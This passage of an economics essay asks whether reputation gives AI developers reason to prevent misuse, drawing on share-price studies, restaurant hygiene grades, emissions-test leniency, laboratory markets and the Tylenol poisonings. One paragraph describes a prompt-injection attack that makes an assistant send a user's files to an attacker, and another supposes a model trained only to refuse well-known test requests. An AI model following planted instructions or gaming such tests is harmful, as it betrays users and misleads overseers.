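The heaviest penalties in these studies follow harm to investors. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied American firms that had published false accounts. When the news came out, these firms lost 38% of their market value on average. About a quarter of that loss corrected a share price inflated by the false figures, and 9% of the loss reflected expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds, or about 25% of the firm's value, came from lost reputation.

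Armour and colleagues compared harm to customers and investors with harm to everyone else. They used an unusual practice of British financial regulators, who between 2001 and early 2011 normally said nothing about an investigation until it was over, and then published the offence, the fine and any compensation together. Shareholder lawsuits were also almost unknown. Investors therefore learned nearly everything at once, whereas in American cases that drag on for years they have to guess at the legal bill.

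Of 341 enforcement cases, 83 involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. Armour and colleagues dropped those in which news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else had happened to the firm at about the same time. They divided the remaining 40 by type of victim.

| Average, as a share of the firm's value | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Third parties harmed (14 cases) |
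|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None (a statistically insignificant gain of 0.43%) |

Across all 40 cases, Armour and colleagues put reputational losses at nearly nine times the fines, or closer to five times fines and compensation combined. But these are averages, and all of the loss came from cases in which firms had harmed customers or investors. Regulators had fined firms slightly more heavily for harming third parties, so regulators, at least, did not regard those offences as trivial.

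Four of the 14 third-party cases are the closest parallels to AI misuse in the share-price literature. In these cases, Royal Bank of Scotland, Abbey National, Northern Bank and Bank of Scotland broke rules requiring banks to guard against money laundering by their clients. Such a bank, like a developer whose model helps a swindler, provides an ordinary service to a paying customer who may be using it for crime, and the harm falls on other people.

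Fourteen cases are very few, however. The published test statistics imply a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so a real loss of 1% could easily have gone unnoticed. Half of the third-party cases were failures to report transactions properly, which would anger almost nobody. Armour and colleagues also suggest that investors may have been relieved to learn that the firm had not cheated its own customers. Still, the difference between the two groups is statistically significant. It shrinks from 2.8 to 1.5 percentage points after allowing for the size of the firm, the size of the payment, the industry and the 2007 financial crisis. Armour and colleagues checked whether the penalty reflected forgone profit from practices that the firms had to abandon, and found no sign that it did.

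The larger samples come from studies of pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine (1999), in *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs*, made the same argument about polluters that Polinsky and Shavell later made about pizza deliveries. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, it harms fishermen downstream who are not its customers, while the people who buy its metal plating still get a good product. But customers or employees might object to pollution on principle, or suspect that a firm careless with its waste was also careless with its products, and neighbours might resist its next factory.

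Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, tested this on cases from 1980 to 2000. A first report that a firm had broken environmental law cut its share value by 1.69% on average. Among the 148 cases with figures for penalties, the average share loss was 0.62% of the firm's value, while fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26%, more than enough to account for what shareholders lost. When cases that the press first reported at settlement are left out, about a fifth of the share loss seemed to be reputational, but that fifth was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Firms that later paid larger fines or damages had lost more at the first news, while the type of environmental harm made no clear difference.

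The sample ended before social media and before most investors considered companies' environmental records, so the result might have been out of date. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, checked the original analysis and repeated it on newer cases. Reputational penalties were still insignificant on average, and share prices fell less than before. Average legal penalties had risen in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the firms that paid them. If legal penalties are a firm's only loss, they deter it less as they shrink relative to its value.

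Jones and Rubin (2001), in *Effects of harmful environmental events on reputations of firms*, chose events that angered the public but neither made the firm's product worse nor betrayed the trust of its workers or suppliers. They found no significant overall reaction in share prices to 73 such events at oil and electric power companies between 1970 and 1992. In their view, only those whom a firm has harmed or might harm will punish it. But most American households at the time could not choose their electricity supplier, so even customers furious about a spill had to keep paying. The result may be due as much to customers' inability to switch as to a lack of concern.

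### Which misuse harms customers?

Most AI misuse resembles the pollution cases, because the victims are usually strangers to the developer. If the developer's customers react as a polluter's customers do, L will consist almost entirely of fines and damages. A developer that isn't legally responsible for its users' crimes would then lose very little.

Some misuse does harm customers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email so that an AI assistant reading it sends its user's private files to the attacker. A criminal can break into a customer's account and read months of confidential conversations. A prankster can get a shop's chatbot to insult other shoppers, which embarrasses the business that pays for the model. Pupils can use a school's AI system to bully classmates who also use it. In these cases the customer has the same reason to leave as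 the buyer of a faulty tyre, so developers should need less outside pressure to prevent such misuse.

As more people use chatbots, more victims of AI-assisted fraud will also be customers of the developer whose model the fraudster used. This probably won't make customers much more likely to punish the developer. A driver who gives up Firestone tyres is safer, but cancelling a chatbot subscription after a fraud doesn't protect the customer, because the fraudster can keep using the same model. Cancelling is a protest, so it depends on how much people care and whether they know which developer to blame.

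The studies don't rule out modest penalties. In the earlier example, the developer worth $500 billion bought protection against a scandal that would cost it $1 billion. That is 0.2% of its value, far too little for Armour and colleagues to have detected in 14 cases. Investors might therefore expect harm to strangers to cost a firm enough to justify a cheap safeguard, even if no event study detected the effect. But a reputational penalty large enough to make a developer give up a profitable product should have been detectable in the hundreds of pollution cases.

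### When an outsider does the damage

Data breaches also resemble misuse in that an outside criminal causes the harm and the firm fails to prevent it. Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2026), in *Hacking corporate reputations*, found that share prices fell by 1% to 1.5% around a breach. Surveys showed that the firm's brand had weakened, press and social media coverage became more hostile, and managers talked more about reputation on conference calls with investors. So people hold a firm responsible for failing to stop a criminal. But the stolen records usually belong to the firm's own customers or employees, so the finding provides little evidence about how people react when strangers are harmed.

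The same researchers looked at 2,700 other damaging events from a database of environmental, social and governance controversies. They found that share prices fell by similar amounts and that more customers left the firms involved. This is the best evidence in these studies that a wider range of misconduct can drive customers away. But the share losses include whatever fines and damages investors expected, and the events mix harm to customers with harm to others, so these results do not contradict the pollution studies.

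The firms' responses matter because concern for reputation may produce working safeguards or only a better image. After a breach, firms improved their computer security. After both kinds of event, they also gave an extra $1.85 million a year to charity for four years and became more likely to set up a charitable foundation. Political donations rose too, particularly at firms with large government contracts. Pay rose by as much as $1,200 per worker where a breach had exposed employees' records, but not after other breaches. Akey and colleagues describe this as a rational matching of the repair to the people the firm had offended. By the same logic, a developer whose model has harmed strangers may spend money on reassuring customers, staff and officials, either through better safeguards or through donations, which might be cheaper.

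### Do managers respond to the share price?

Even a large fall in the share price prevents harm only if managers expect it and change what they do. Marcus and Bromiley doubted that managers would. In the car recalls they studied, about 39% of the share-price reactions were positive, and on 56% of recall days the *Wall Street Journal* carried other news about the same company. A manager who remembered only a few recalls could conclude that investors did not mind them. Marcus and Bromiley cite a Ford finance executive who decided that the share price was no guide to how the company was doing, after noticing that it fell on the day a court acquitted Ford over its Pinto car and rose after Ford announced a quarterly loss.

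The Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, had a fuel tank that could burst into flames when another vehicle hit it from behind. By 1978 the safety regulator had counted 27 deaths. Bromiley and Marcus used the case to ask how likely a recall would have to be before selling such a car stopped paying. Their formula is a close relative of the yearly test:

G = I − P × C

G is the expected gain from selling the defective car, I is the extra income from selling it, P is the chance of a recall, and C is the recall's cost to the firm. Leaving the tank unchanged saved between $11 and $23 on each of 1.5 million cars, and launching earlier increased profit. Bromiley and Marcus estimate that I, after subtracting the cost of lawsuits, was between $5.3 million and $21 million in 1981 dollars. Selling the car becomes unprofitable once the chance of a recall exceeds the figure in the table, which varies with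 managers' estimate of the recall's cost.

| Managers' measure of what a recall costs | If the defect earns $5.3 million | If it earns $21 million |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs, including lost sales | 16% | 14% |
| Average two-day fall in share price | 20% | 79% |
| Average share-price change over 21 days, including the rebound | 63% | It always pays |

They thought the real chance of a recall might well be below 10%. Between 1981 and 1987 the regulator asked American manufacturers for 29 recalls, and only seven of those requests led to any recall. On these figures, a manager who looked only at profit would have sold the car, whichever measure he or she used.

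The calculation probably understates the stock market's reaction, because it applies the average fall of 0.64% to a recall of 1.5 million cars, when typical recalls of the period involved tens of thousands. For Ford, a 0.64% fall came to about $27 million, less than even the lowest estimate of the direct costs of recalling that many cars. The low odds of a recall are the stronger part of the argument. They correspond to the low odds that people would notice AI misuse and trace it to the developer.

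The evidence on what happens after recalls is more encouraging. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) followed 27 makes of car in the United States from 1995 to 2011. They compared the size of a make's recalls in one year with its reliability the next year and with injuries from vehicle faults the year after that. Larger recalls preceded better reliability, fewer injuries and fewer later recalls. Reliability improved across a make's new cars, including models it had not recalled, so the makers seem to have done more than repair the faulty cars.

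The effect was modest. An increase in recalls equal to about four times a make's yearly sales was associated with roughly seven fewer injuries per million cars sold, from an average of 70. Unusually bad years also tend to be followed by more normal ones even if the carmaker learns nothing, and the researchers' adjustment for earlier trends may not have fully removed this tendency.

Even if recalls make later cars safer, the share price may not be the reason. Kalaignanam and colleagues measured how many cars a make recalled, not how much its shareholders lost. A recall forces engineers to find out what went wrong, costs money and brings in the regulator, and any of these could lead to safer cars. Marcus and Bromiley could therefore be right that the stock market is an unreliable deterrent, even if recalls improve safety. AI misuse seldom triggers a comparable process, because the model has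 done what its user asked, nobody returns it, and the developer may never hear of the harm.

Kalaignanam and colleagues found that car makes with high consumer ratings improved less after large recalls, and that the most admired makes showed no improvement distinguishable from zero. They suggest that a good reputation shields a firm from blame and so weakens its motive to learn. In Jovanovic's model, by contrast, the firm with the longest clean record is the most careful. Both can be true if a strong reputation encourages care before a failure and complacency after one. An AI developer known for safety might then need more outside scrutiny after its first serious misuse scandal than a less trusted competitor would.

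Some AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, became leaders in the field as private companies, with no share price to watch. Private investors value such firms when they buy in, but these deals may be months apart, and by then new products and sales figures have affected the valuation more than any one scandal. Google and Meta have traded shares, but AI models are only part of what they sell. For a company worth $2 trillion, a scandal that costs $1 billion reduces its value by 0.05%, which is too small to detect among ordinary daily movements. A manager at any of these firms will learn more about the harm from a misuse scandal by looking at cancelled contracts, resignations and rejected job offers.

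## Field studies, laboratory markets and surveys: what buyers reward

Share prices reflect what investors expect customers to do. Economists have also studied customers directly, in restaurants, at garages and in laboratories where students trade for real money. Unlike a fall in the share price, these studies can show separately whether buyers can tell a careful firm from a careless one and whether they reward the careful firm when they can.

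### Grades in restaurant windows

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county had voted to make restaurants display their health inspection grades in the window. Inspectors had scored kitchens for years, but from 16 January 1998 they also left a card after each visit, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county adopted the rule months later than others, and until then their restaurants could choose whether to show the card.

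Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared inspection scores, sales and hospital admissions before and after restaurants had to display hygiene grade cards. Without cards, a restaurant's sales did not change with its hygiene score. With compulsory display, restaurants with an A sold 5.7% more than before, those with a B sold 0.7% more, and those with a C sold 1% less. Average sales were about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 a year more in extra sales than a B. If a third of that was profit, an owner could sensibly spend up to $4,300 a year to get an A rather than a B.

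Restaurants' scores rose by 5.3% where they had to show the card and by 3.9% where showing it was optional. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003.

Higher scores do not necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, however. After the change, a striking number of restaurants scored exactly 90. Jin and Leslie thought the most likely reason was that inspectors overlooked a small violation when a restaurant would otherwise have scored 89. They therefore looked for an effect on health, and estimated that compulsory cards had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. That figure became famous, and officials elsewhere cited it when they introduced their own grades.

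The finding that restaurant grade cards reduced foodborne illness has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reproduced the original result, then extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The longer series shows that southern California had one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks in the mid-1990s, apparently caused mainly by eggs from a single large ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell across the whole region. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella cases dropped by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, as if they too had introduced grade cards that year, they found an "effect" of about the same size.

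In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that this might be because the Los Angeles cards had also improved hygiene in nearby counties. The outbreak seems a simpler explanation. Illness had started to fall before Los Angeles introduced its cards, and it also fell in San Diego, 120 miles away, which had graded restaurants since 1947.

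Hospital admissions for foodborne illness may be too crude a measure to show whether grading helps. Los Angeles County had between 309 and 431 of these admissions a year, so a fall of a fifth would mean 60 to 90 fewer a year. A single salmonella outbreak in 2014 put about 190 Californians in hospital. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader warned that a handful of outbreaks account for most admissions, which makes even a large benefit from grading hard to detect.

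Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and sales, so the evidence that diners reward visible grades still stands. The evidence that they got safer food in return is weak. However, a later study, *Digitizing Disclosure*, suggests that visible grades can change what restaurants do. It reports that when the review site Yelp began to show hygiene scores in San Francisco, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with other restaurants. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

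Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that reputation gave restaurants some incentive to stay clean even without hygiene cards. This incentive came partly from belonging to a chain, and it also varied with the number of repeat customers in an area. But franchisees, who run a branch under the chain's name as their own business, tended to rely on the reputation that other branches had earned. The cards still significantly improved hygiene scores, and Jin and Leslie concluded that reputation may be a poor substitute for full information.

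AI developers have a weaker incentive than these restaurants, because diners who avoid a dirty kitchen protect their own health, whereas misuse safeguards mainly protect people other than the buyer. Diners could also rely on county inspectors, who made about 75,000 visits in 2003 alone. Anyone grading misuse safeguards would need to test them just as persistently, since a model's resistance to jailbreaks can change with each update.

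Such a grade could also go wrong, as restaurant grades have. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that New York's inspectors differed too much from one another for the city's grades to be reliable. Leslie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that the lesson of the restaurant grade cards did not apply everywhere. Health insurers, he said, might adjust their behaviour to whatever a grade measured, even if it measured the wrong things. A developer could do the same by training a model to refuse the requests on a well-known list and neglecting those a real criminal would make.

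### Customers who want a lenient inspector

In car emissions testing, the customer's interests conflict with the public's, whereas diners and health inspectors want the same thing. New York State leaves emissions tests to private garages, and the driver, who pays for the test, wants the car to pass. If a car passes when it should fail, other people breathe the exhaust. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot attract drivers with discounts, but they can attract them by passing their cars. A loyal driver may also bring in repair work worth thousands of dollars a year.

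Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised that figure by roughly 0.07 percentage points, which means that about one in every hundred cars that would normally fail passed instead.

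The researchers never saw a mechanic cheat, and cars in busy areas might simply be cleaner. Three comparisons make that unlikely.

- Some stations test only the vehicles of one organisation, such as a police department or a university, and so have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise when other stations were close by.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars from before the 2001 model year but had little or no effect on newer ones. A mechanic can fake a pass by erasing the fault codes in the car's computer, and the rules made this trick much easier with the older cars.
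- Owners of luxury cars seldom shop around after a failed test, and competition did not raise their pass rates.

New stations responded to competition at least three times as strongly as established ones. Of the newcomers, 40% stopped testing within a year and another 34% the following year. That fits the theory that a firm that may not last long has little reason to protect its name.

An AI model that refuses a request is like a garage that fails a car at inspection. The refusal protects other people but inconveniences the customer, who may have an easy alternative. If users behave like drivers, a developer that tightens its filters will lose some of them to laxer competitors, and new developers with few customers will be the most tempted to be lax. Reputation works only when customers can leave, but their ability to leave would then weaken safeguards. The luxury cars suggest an exception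 for customers who would find it hard to switch, since a developer can refuse their requests with less risk of losing them.

The parallel has limits, most of which favour AI developers. Drivers want only a pass from an emissions test, and the law stopped garages from competing on price. People also choose an AI model for its price, speed and ability, and most never ask for anything that a sensible filter would block. Only an improper pass will satisfy a driver with a dirty car, whereas many users who complain about refusals asked for something harmless. A developer can satisfy those users without helping criminals by making its filters more accurate, as Anthropic's newer classifiers do. Leniency is also easier to expose in a chatbot, which a reporter can test in an afternoon, than at a garage, where only the mechanic and the driver know about it.

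In another respect, the garages had more reason than AI developers to behave well, because they were breaking the law and could lose their licences. The state carried out nearly 7,000 audits in 2010, after which it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Many misuse safeguards are voluntary, so a developer that relaxes one may risk only its reputation.

In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) shows that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new competitors by specialising, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response. The AI examples that fit these conditions are cases where reputation already works best. A developer might specialise in schools, where a strict filter is part of what the customer is buying. Managers may also refuse to make sexual images of children at any price, though they may feel little about one more spam email.

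### A laboratory market for repairs

Field studies can rarely vary one condition at a time, but *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) did so in a laboratory with 936 students. Credence goods are those, such as car repairs and medical treatment, whose buyers cannot tell which quality they need and may not know even afterwards whether the seller provided it. Misuse safeguards are similar because ordinary customers cannot judge them either.

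Students played in groups of four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. Each round went as follows.

1. The seller set a price for a minor repair and a price for a major one, in whole points from 1 to 11.
2. The buyer saw the prices and decided whether to trade. If not, both received 1.6 points.
3. If they traded, the seller learned which repair the buyer needed. Either was equally likely. A minor repair cost the seller 2 points and a major one 6.
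4. The seller chose which repair to carry out and which price to charge. A repair that solved the problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and one that did not was worth nothing.

A seller who charged 8 points for a major repair earned 2 points by doing it and 6 by doing only the minor repair. The buyer would find out at the end of the round if the problem was major, but would not notice if it was minor, because the minor repair was enough.

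The researchers varied four rules in every combination, which gave 16 versions of the market. Under *liability*, the seller had to do a repair that solved the problem. Under *verifiability*, the seller could charge only for the repair actually done. Under *reputation*, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before. Under *competition*, buyers could choose among all four sellers. Without competition, the computer paired buyers and sellers at random.

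The table shows the results without verifiability. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved between them.

| | Buyers who traded | Major problems given a minor repair | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No liability** | | | |
| Neither reputation nor competition | 45% | 53% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
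| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| **Liability** | | | |
| Neither reputation nor competition | 82% | Impossible | 84% |
| Reputation | 76% | Impossible | 72% |
| Competition | 99% | Impossible | 92% |
| Reputation and competition | 98% | Impossible | 96% |

Liability made the market work, but reputation made little difference. When buyers could recognise sellers, more of them were willing to trade, and overcharging fell from 88% of cases to 62%. But sellers did not become more likely to fix a major problem, and the rise in efficiency from 18% to 27% could be due to chance. Without liability, buyers mostly earned less than the 1.6 points they would have got by staying out of the market. Competition lowered the average price from about 7.1 points to 5.4 but did not make sellers more honest. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this when price cuts remove the premium that rewards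 honesty.

Verifiability worked far less well than liability, although in theory it should have worked equally well. The prediction relied on sellers setting prices that earned them the same profit on either repair, but hardly any did. A typical seller asked 6 points for a minor repair and 8 for a major one, and so earned 4 points on the first and 2 on the second. Efficiency was 16% with verifiability alone and 46% when buyers could also recognise sellers and choose among them, still far below the level reached with liability. A developer that publishes a list of its safeguards gives its customers something like verifiability, because they know what it has installed but not whether it is enough.

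Reputation may have done so little because buyers learned little about each seller. Dulleck and colleagues discuss earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which buyers could see the quality of every purchase afterwards. In those experiments, reputation made the market more efficient, and competition helped further. In the repair market, a buyer randomly paired with sellers met each one about four times in 16 rounds and had a major problem in only about two of those meetings. Buyers also didn't know what had happened to other buyers. People who use a chatbot for ordinary work learn even less about its misuse safeguards.

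The experiment left out the reviews, journalists and courts that real markets have. Real firms also hope to stay in business for longer than 16 rounds and may have brands worth billions to protect, whereas the students earned about €14 each. These differences suggest that the experiment understates what reputation can do. It also overstates what liability can do, because the computer did not let a liable seller provide too little, which made liability more like a safety standard that everyone obeys. A real victim has to discover the harm, find a lawyer and prove the case.

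With neither liability nor verifiability, 27% of sellers still always provided the right repair, although only conscience stopped them from cheating. Some developers would presumably keep their safeguards for the same reason, but customers would find it hard to tell which ones.

### Paying to spare a stranger

The buyer was the victim in the repair market, but Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a market in which the victim was a third party. Each session in Switzerland had six sellers, five buyers and five bystanders, who all started every round with 100 points. Sellers could offer one of two products, each worth 50 points to a buyer. One cost nothing to make but took 60 points from a bystander if anyone bought it. The other cost the seller 10 points to make and harmed nobody. In each of the 24 rounds, sellers chose a product and a price, and buyers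 then took turns picking from the remaining offers.

About 45% of the products that people bought were harmless, whereas only the harmful product would have sold if everyone had cared only about money. The share did not fall as the players gained experience. Harmless products sold for more than harmful ones, but the difference was less than the 10 points they cost to make, so buyers and sellers shared the cost of sparing the bystander.

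When the researchers added more sellers, prices fell, but the share of harmless products rose slightly. Buyers who paid less may have felt freer to be considerate. In another version, buyers had to ask to find out whether a product was harmful. Fewer bought the harmless product, particularly when asking cost a little money, but the effect was small. A separate group made the same choices alone, outside any market, and spared the bystander only slightly more often.

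The laboratory result is much more encouraging than the emissions tests, where more competition meant more harm to outsiders. Customers' own interests probably explain much of the difference. A driver who gets an honest test may face hundreds of dollars in repairs, while the harmless product in the laboratory was as good as the harmful one and cost only a few points more. A misuse safeguard is closer to the harmless product if customers never notice it, and closer to the honest emissions test if it often blocks their legitimate work.

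The result also depends on where the buyers live. *Do markets erode social responsibility?* (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2013) repeated the experiment in China. Outside a market, Chinese participants showed as much concern for others as Swiss participants did, but harmful products were significantly more common in the Chinese markets. A developer that sells worldwide cannot assume that all its customers will react to a scandal as strongly as the most indignant ones.

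Nearly half of purchases in the laboratory spared a stranger, yet companies that harm strangers see little penalty in their share prices. One explanation is that Bartling and Weber's buyers knew exactly what harm each product did and to whom, and each purchase decided whether one person in the same experiment kept 60 points. Cancelling a chatbot subscription in protest spares no particular person, so a subscriber who cares just as much has a much weaker reason to pay more for a safer model.

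Participants in experiments also know that researchers are recording what they do, and they give up little by being generous with a few points. So the 45% is better read as evidence that many people care about strangers than as a forecast of how many would pay for safeguards. The experiment measured only this concern, because it hid the sellers' identities from one round to the next so that none could build a reputation.

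### What worries the buyer of an AI model?

None of these studies involved AI, and a survey about AI would not settle the matter unless its questions were very specific. People who tell a pollster they worry about AI safety may have any of several concerns, only some of which give a developer a reason to prevent misuse.

| The customer's worry | Would changing to a safer developer protect the customer? | What the worry rewards |
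|---|---|---|
| The developer will leak my conversations | Yes | Data security |
| The model will give me wrong answers | Yes | Accuracy |
| An attacker will turn my AI assistant against me | Yes | Protection against prompt injection |
| A swindler will use a chatbot to cheat me | No | Very little, unless many customers leave in protest |
| Someone will use the model to hurt strangers | No | Misuse safeguards, if conscience is strong enough |

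A survey that asks only about "safety" or "trust" combines all five in one figure. A developer could read a high figure as a reason to spend more on privacy and accuracy, which its customers can experience for themselves, and do nothing about fraud.

People can also tell a survey that they care about something without giving anything up, so their answers can be a poor guide to where they spend their money. Most people in Los Angeles in 1997 would have told a pollster that they cared whether restaurant kitchens were clean, yet sales did not respond to changes in hygiene until restaurants had hygiene cards in their windows. New York drivers probably liked clean air, but they still preferred garages that passed their cars in emissions tests.

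A choice experiment comes closer to a real decision. Researchers show people pairs of products that differ in price and several other features, and work out from many choices how much people value each feature. To measure the value of misuse prevention, they would have to vary it separately from data security and accuracy, and include the harmless requests it causes a product to refuse. A person might, for example, choose between a $20 chatbot that refuses one harmless request in 250 and a $19 chatbot that refuses almost none but that criminals use more often. Even then, participants would be told which chatbot criminals use more, which real customers seldom know. Bartling and Weber's buyers also had information that real customers seldom have.

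If customers could see what they were paying for, each would need to pay only a little to fund a safeguard. The hypothetical safeguard described earlier costs $300 million a year, which is $6 per subscriber for a developer with 50 million subscribers. If only 45% were willing to pay, the same share as in the laboratory, each of them would have to pay about $13 a year, or just over a dollar a month. The developer could recover the cost through a slightly higher price or by keeping customers who would otherwise leave. But it would earn nothing extra if subscribers could not tell its safeguard from a competitor's empty promise.

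Businesses that buy AI models can find out more about them than individuals can, because they can test a model before they sign and write conditions into the contract. They also have more to lose from some kinds of misuse, such as bullying through a school's own chatbot. This gives them a selfish reason to demand safeguards, and their orders are large enough for a developer to notice. But that reason covers only what people do through the buyer's own product. A bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions will want proof that the model keeps account details secret. It has much less reason to ask whether a stranger with a separate account could use the same model to plan an attack on a water supply, and a supplier that spent heavily to prevent this could lose the contract to one that was 5% cheaper.

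## Case histories: ordinary products that other people turned to harm

Makers of painkillers, cars, phones, guns and synthetic DNA have all had to decide how much to spend on stopping outsiders from turning ordinary products to harm. These cases are closer to AI misuse than a recall of faulty tyres is, because the product worked as its maker intended and a criminal caused the harm. They also show how firms responded to the harm, or the threat of it, and why.

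### Tylenol and the sealed bottle

In late September 1982, someone in the Chicago area put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Extra-Strength Tylenol and returned the bottles to shop shelves. Seven people died. As HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020) recounts, investigators connected the first deaths to the capsules almost at once, so the harm was noticed and traced to the product about as well as it can be. But the parent company, Johnson & Johnson, had not foreseen it. A few weeks earlier, its chairman, James Burke, had asked at a planning meeting what might go wrong with a brand as profitable as Tylenol, and nobody could think of anything, according to Moore's *The fight to save Tylenol* (1982).

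Tylenol sales fell by 80% at first. In the company's surveys, 87% of Tylenol users understood that the maker was not responsible, yet 61% said they were unlikely to buy the capsules again. Half said the same about the tablets.

On 5 October Johnson & Johnson recalled all 31 million bottles of capsules, at a cost of about $100 million before tax. The FBI and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, had both advised against a recall, and the FDA changed its position only after an apparent copycat poisoning in California. Business schools still teach the recall as a model of corporate responsibility. *NYT Foster Obit Repeats Tylenol PR Myths* (O'Dwyer's, 2013), an article in a public-relations magazine, is more critical, and points out that almost every shop had already cleared its shelves. TIME's *Tylenol's Miracle Comeback* (1983) reported that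 capsules in triple-sealed packages began to reach the shops within ten weeks, and that Tylenol's market share, which had dropped from 35% to 7%, was back to nearly 29% a year after the poisonings.

Investors expected the Tylenol poisonings to hurt Johnson & Johnson more than they did. Dowdell, Govindaraj and Jain (1992) estimated in *The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* that the company lost 29% of its market value, or $2.31 billion. Tylenol had earned at most a fifth of the company's profits, so investors must have feared other losses too, perhaps from lawsuits or damage to other products. Mitchell (1989) also found losses far above the direct costs in *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, and argued that they supported Klein and Leffler's theory that a valuable name gives a firm a reason to guarantee quality.

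A seal would have been cheap by comparison. Hamm (1983), in *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation*, notes that tamper-resistant packaging had existed since the early 1900s, mainly to deter pilfering, and that the FDA put its cost at one or two cents a package. At two cents, sealing the 31 million recalled bottles would have cost $620,000. If seals would have stopped the poisoner, they were worth buying as long as the chance of a poisoning was above one in 160, counting only the cost of the recall, or one in 3,700, counting the whole fall in market value. But the FDA thought that only 10% to 30% of the packages its new rule would cover were already tamper-resistant, and a firm can fail to buy even a cheap safeguard if its managers have never imagined the crime it would prevent.

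It is hard to say whether concern for reputation or legal pressure led to the seals, because both were present within weeks. Cook County, which includes Chicago, required sealed containers in early October, and Congress held a hearing two weeks after the deaths. On 3 November, Johnson & Johnson told the health secretary in its *Letter to the Honorable Richard S. Schweiker* (1982) that a uniform federal rule was necessary to restore consumer confidence. The FDA published such a rule two days later. Capsules had to comply by February 1983, and everything on the shelves by February 1984.

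The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Cyanide, Tylenol and How Free Markets Make You Safer* gives the market all the credit for tamper-resistant packaging. That is fairly convincing for Johnson & Johnson, which met the FDA's deadline about two months early and used three seals when the rule required one. The FDA also expected that many other manufacturers would have adopted some kind of seal without a rule.

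The case is weaker for its competitors. Dowdell and colleagues examined 28 other drug companies and found that their shares fell around the proceedings on the packaging rule and not around the poisonings, so investors apparently did not expect frightened customers to desert other brands. The shares lost $8.68 billion in all, which is hard to explain by the cost of seals alone. The FDA expected seals to cost $20 million to $40 million a year, which at a 10% interest rate has a present value of $200 million to $400 million even if the expense lasts forever. Investors may have feared further regulation. In Hamm's survey, drug companies' prices had risen by more than the new packaging cost them, and raising prices is easier when every competitor has to buy seals too.

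The 1986 case separates the two motives better, because the rule was already in force. A 23-year-old woman in New York State died after taking poisoned Tylenol capsules. Johnson & Johnson then stopped selling any non-prescription medicine in capsules, although no law required it to. TIME's *A Hard Decision to Swallow* put the cost at up to $150 million. Most competitors said they would keep their capsules, because customers found them easier to swallow and wrongly believed they were more effective. Citeline's *Bristol-Myers Discontinuing OTC Capsule Business* reported that Bristol-Myers gave up its capsules only after a poisoner used its Excedrin brand that June. Meanwhile, the industry's trade association fought attempts to legislate against capsules, according to Pink Sheet's *P-A Forestalled Congressionally Mandated Ad Warnings for Aspirin Products*.

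Even Johnson & Johnson needed two scandals before it withdrew its capsules. After the first, it went back to selling them, for about a penny more per dose than tablets. O'Dwyer's argues that the company already knew tablets were safer but did not want to switch alone while its competitors still offered capsules. TIME reported that the dead woman's mother called the withdrawal "three years too late".

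FDA's *Tamper-Evident Packaging Requirements for Over-The-Counter Human Drug Products* (1994) records that every known death from poisoned non-prescription medicine had involved hard capsules. Two people died in 1991 after taking fake Sudafed capsules from packages that met the rules. The foil had visible cuts and the capsules were the wrong size, but the victims did not notice. The FDA considered banning hard capsules but decided against it, partly because some patients and some drugs need them. It proposed instead that each capsule be sealed. It also proposed changing "tamper-resistant" in its rules to "tamper-evident", since no package can keep out a determined criminal.

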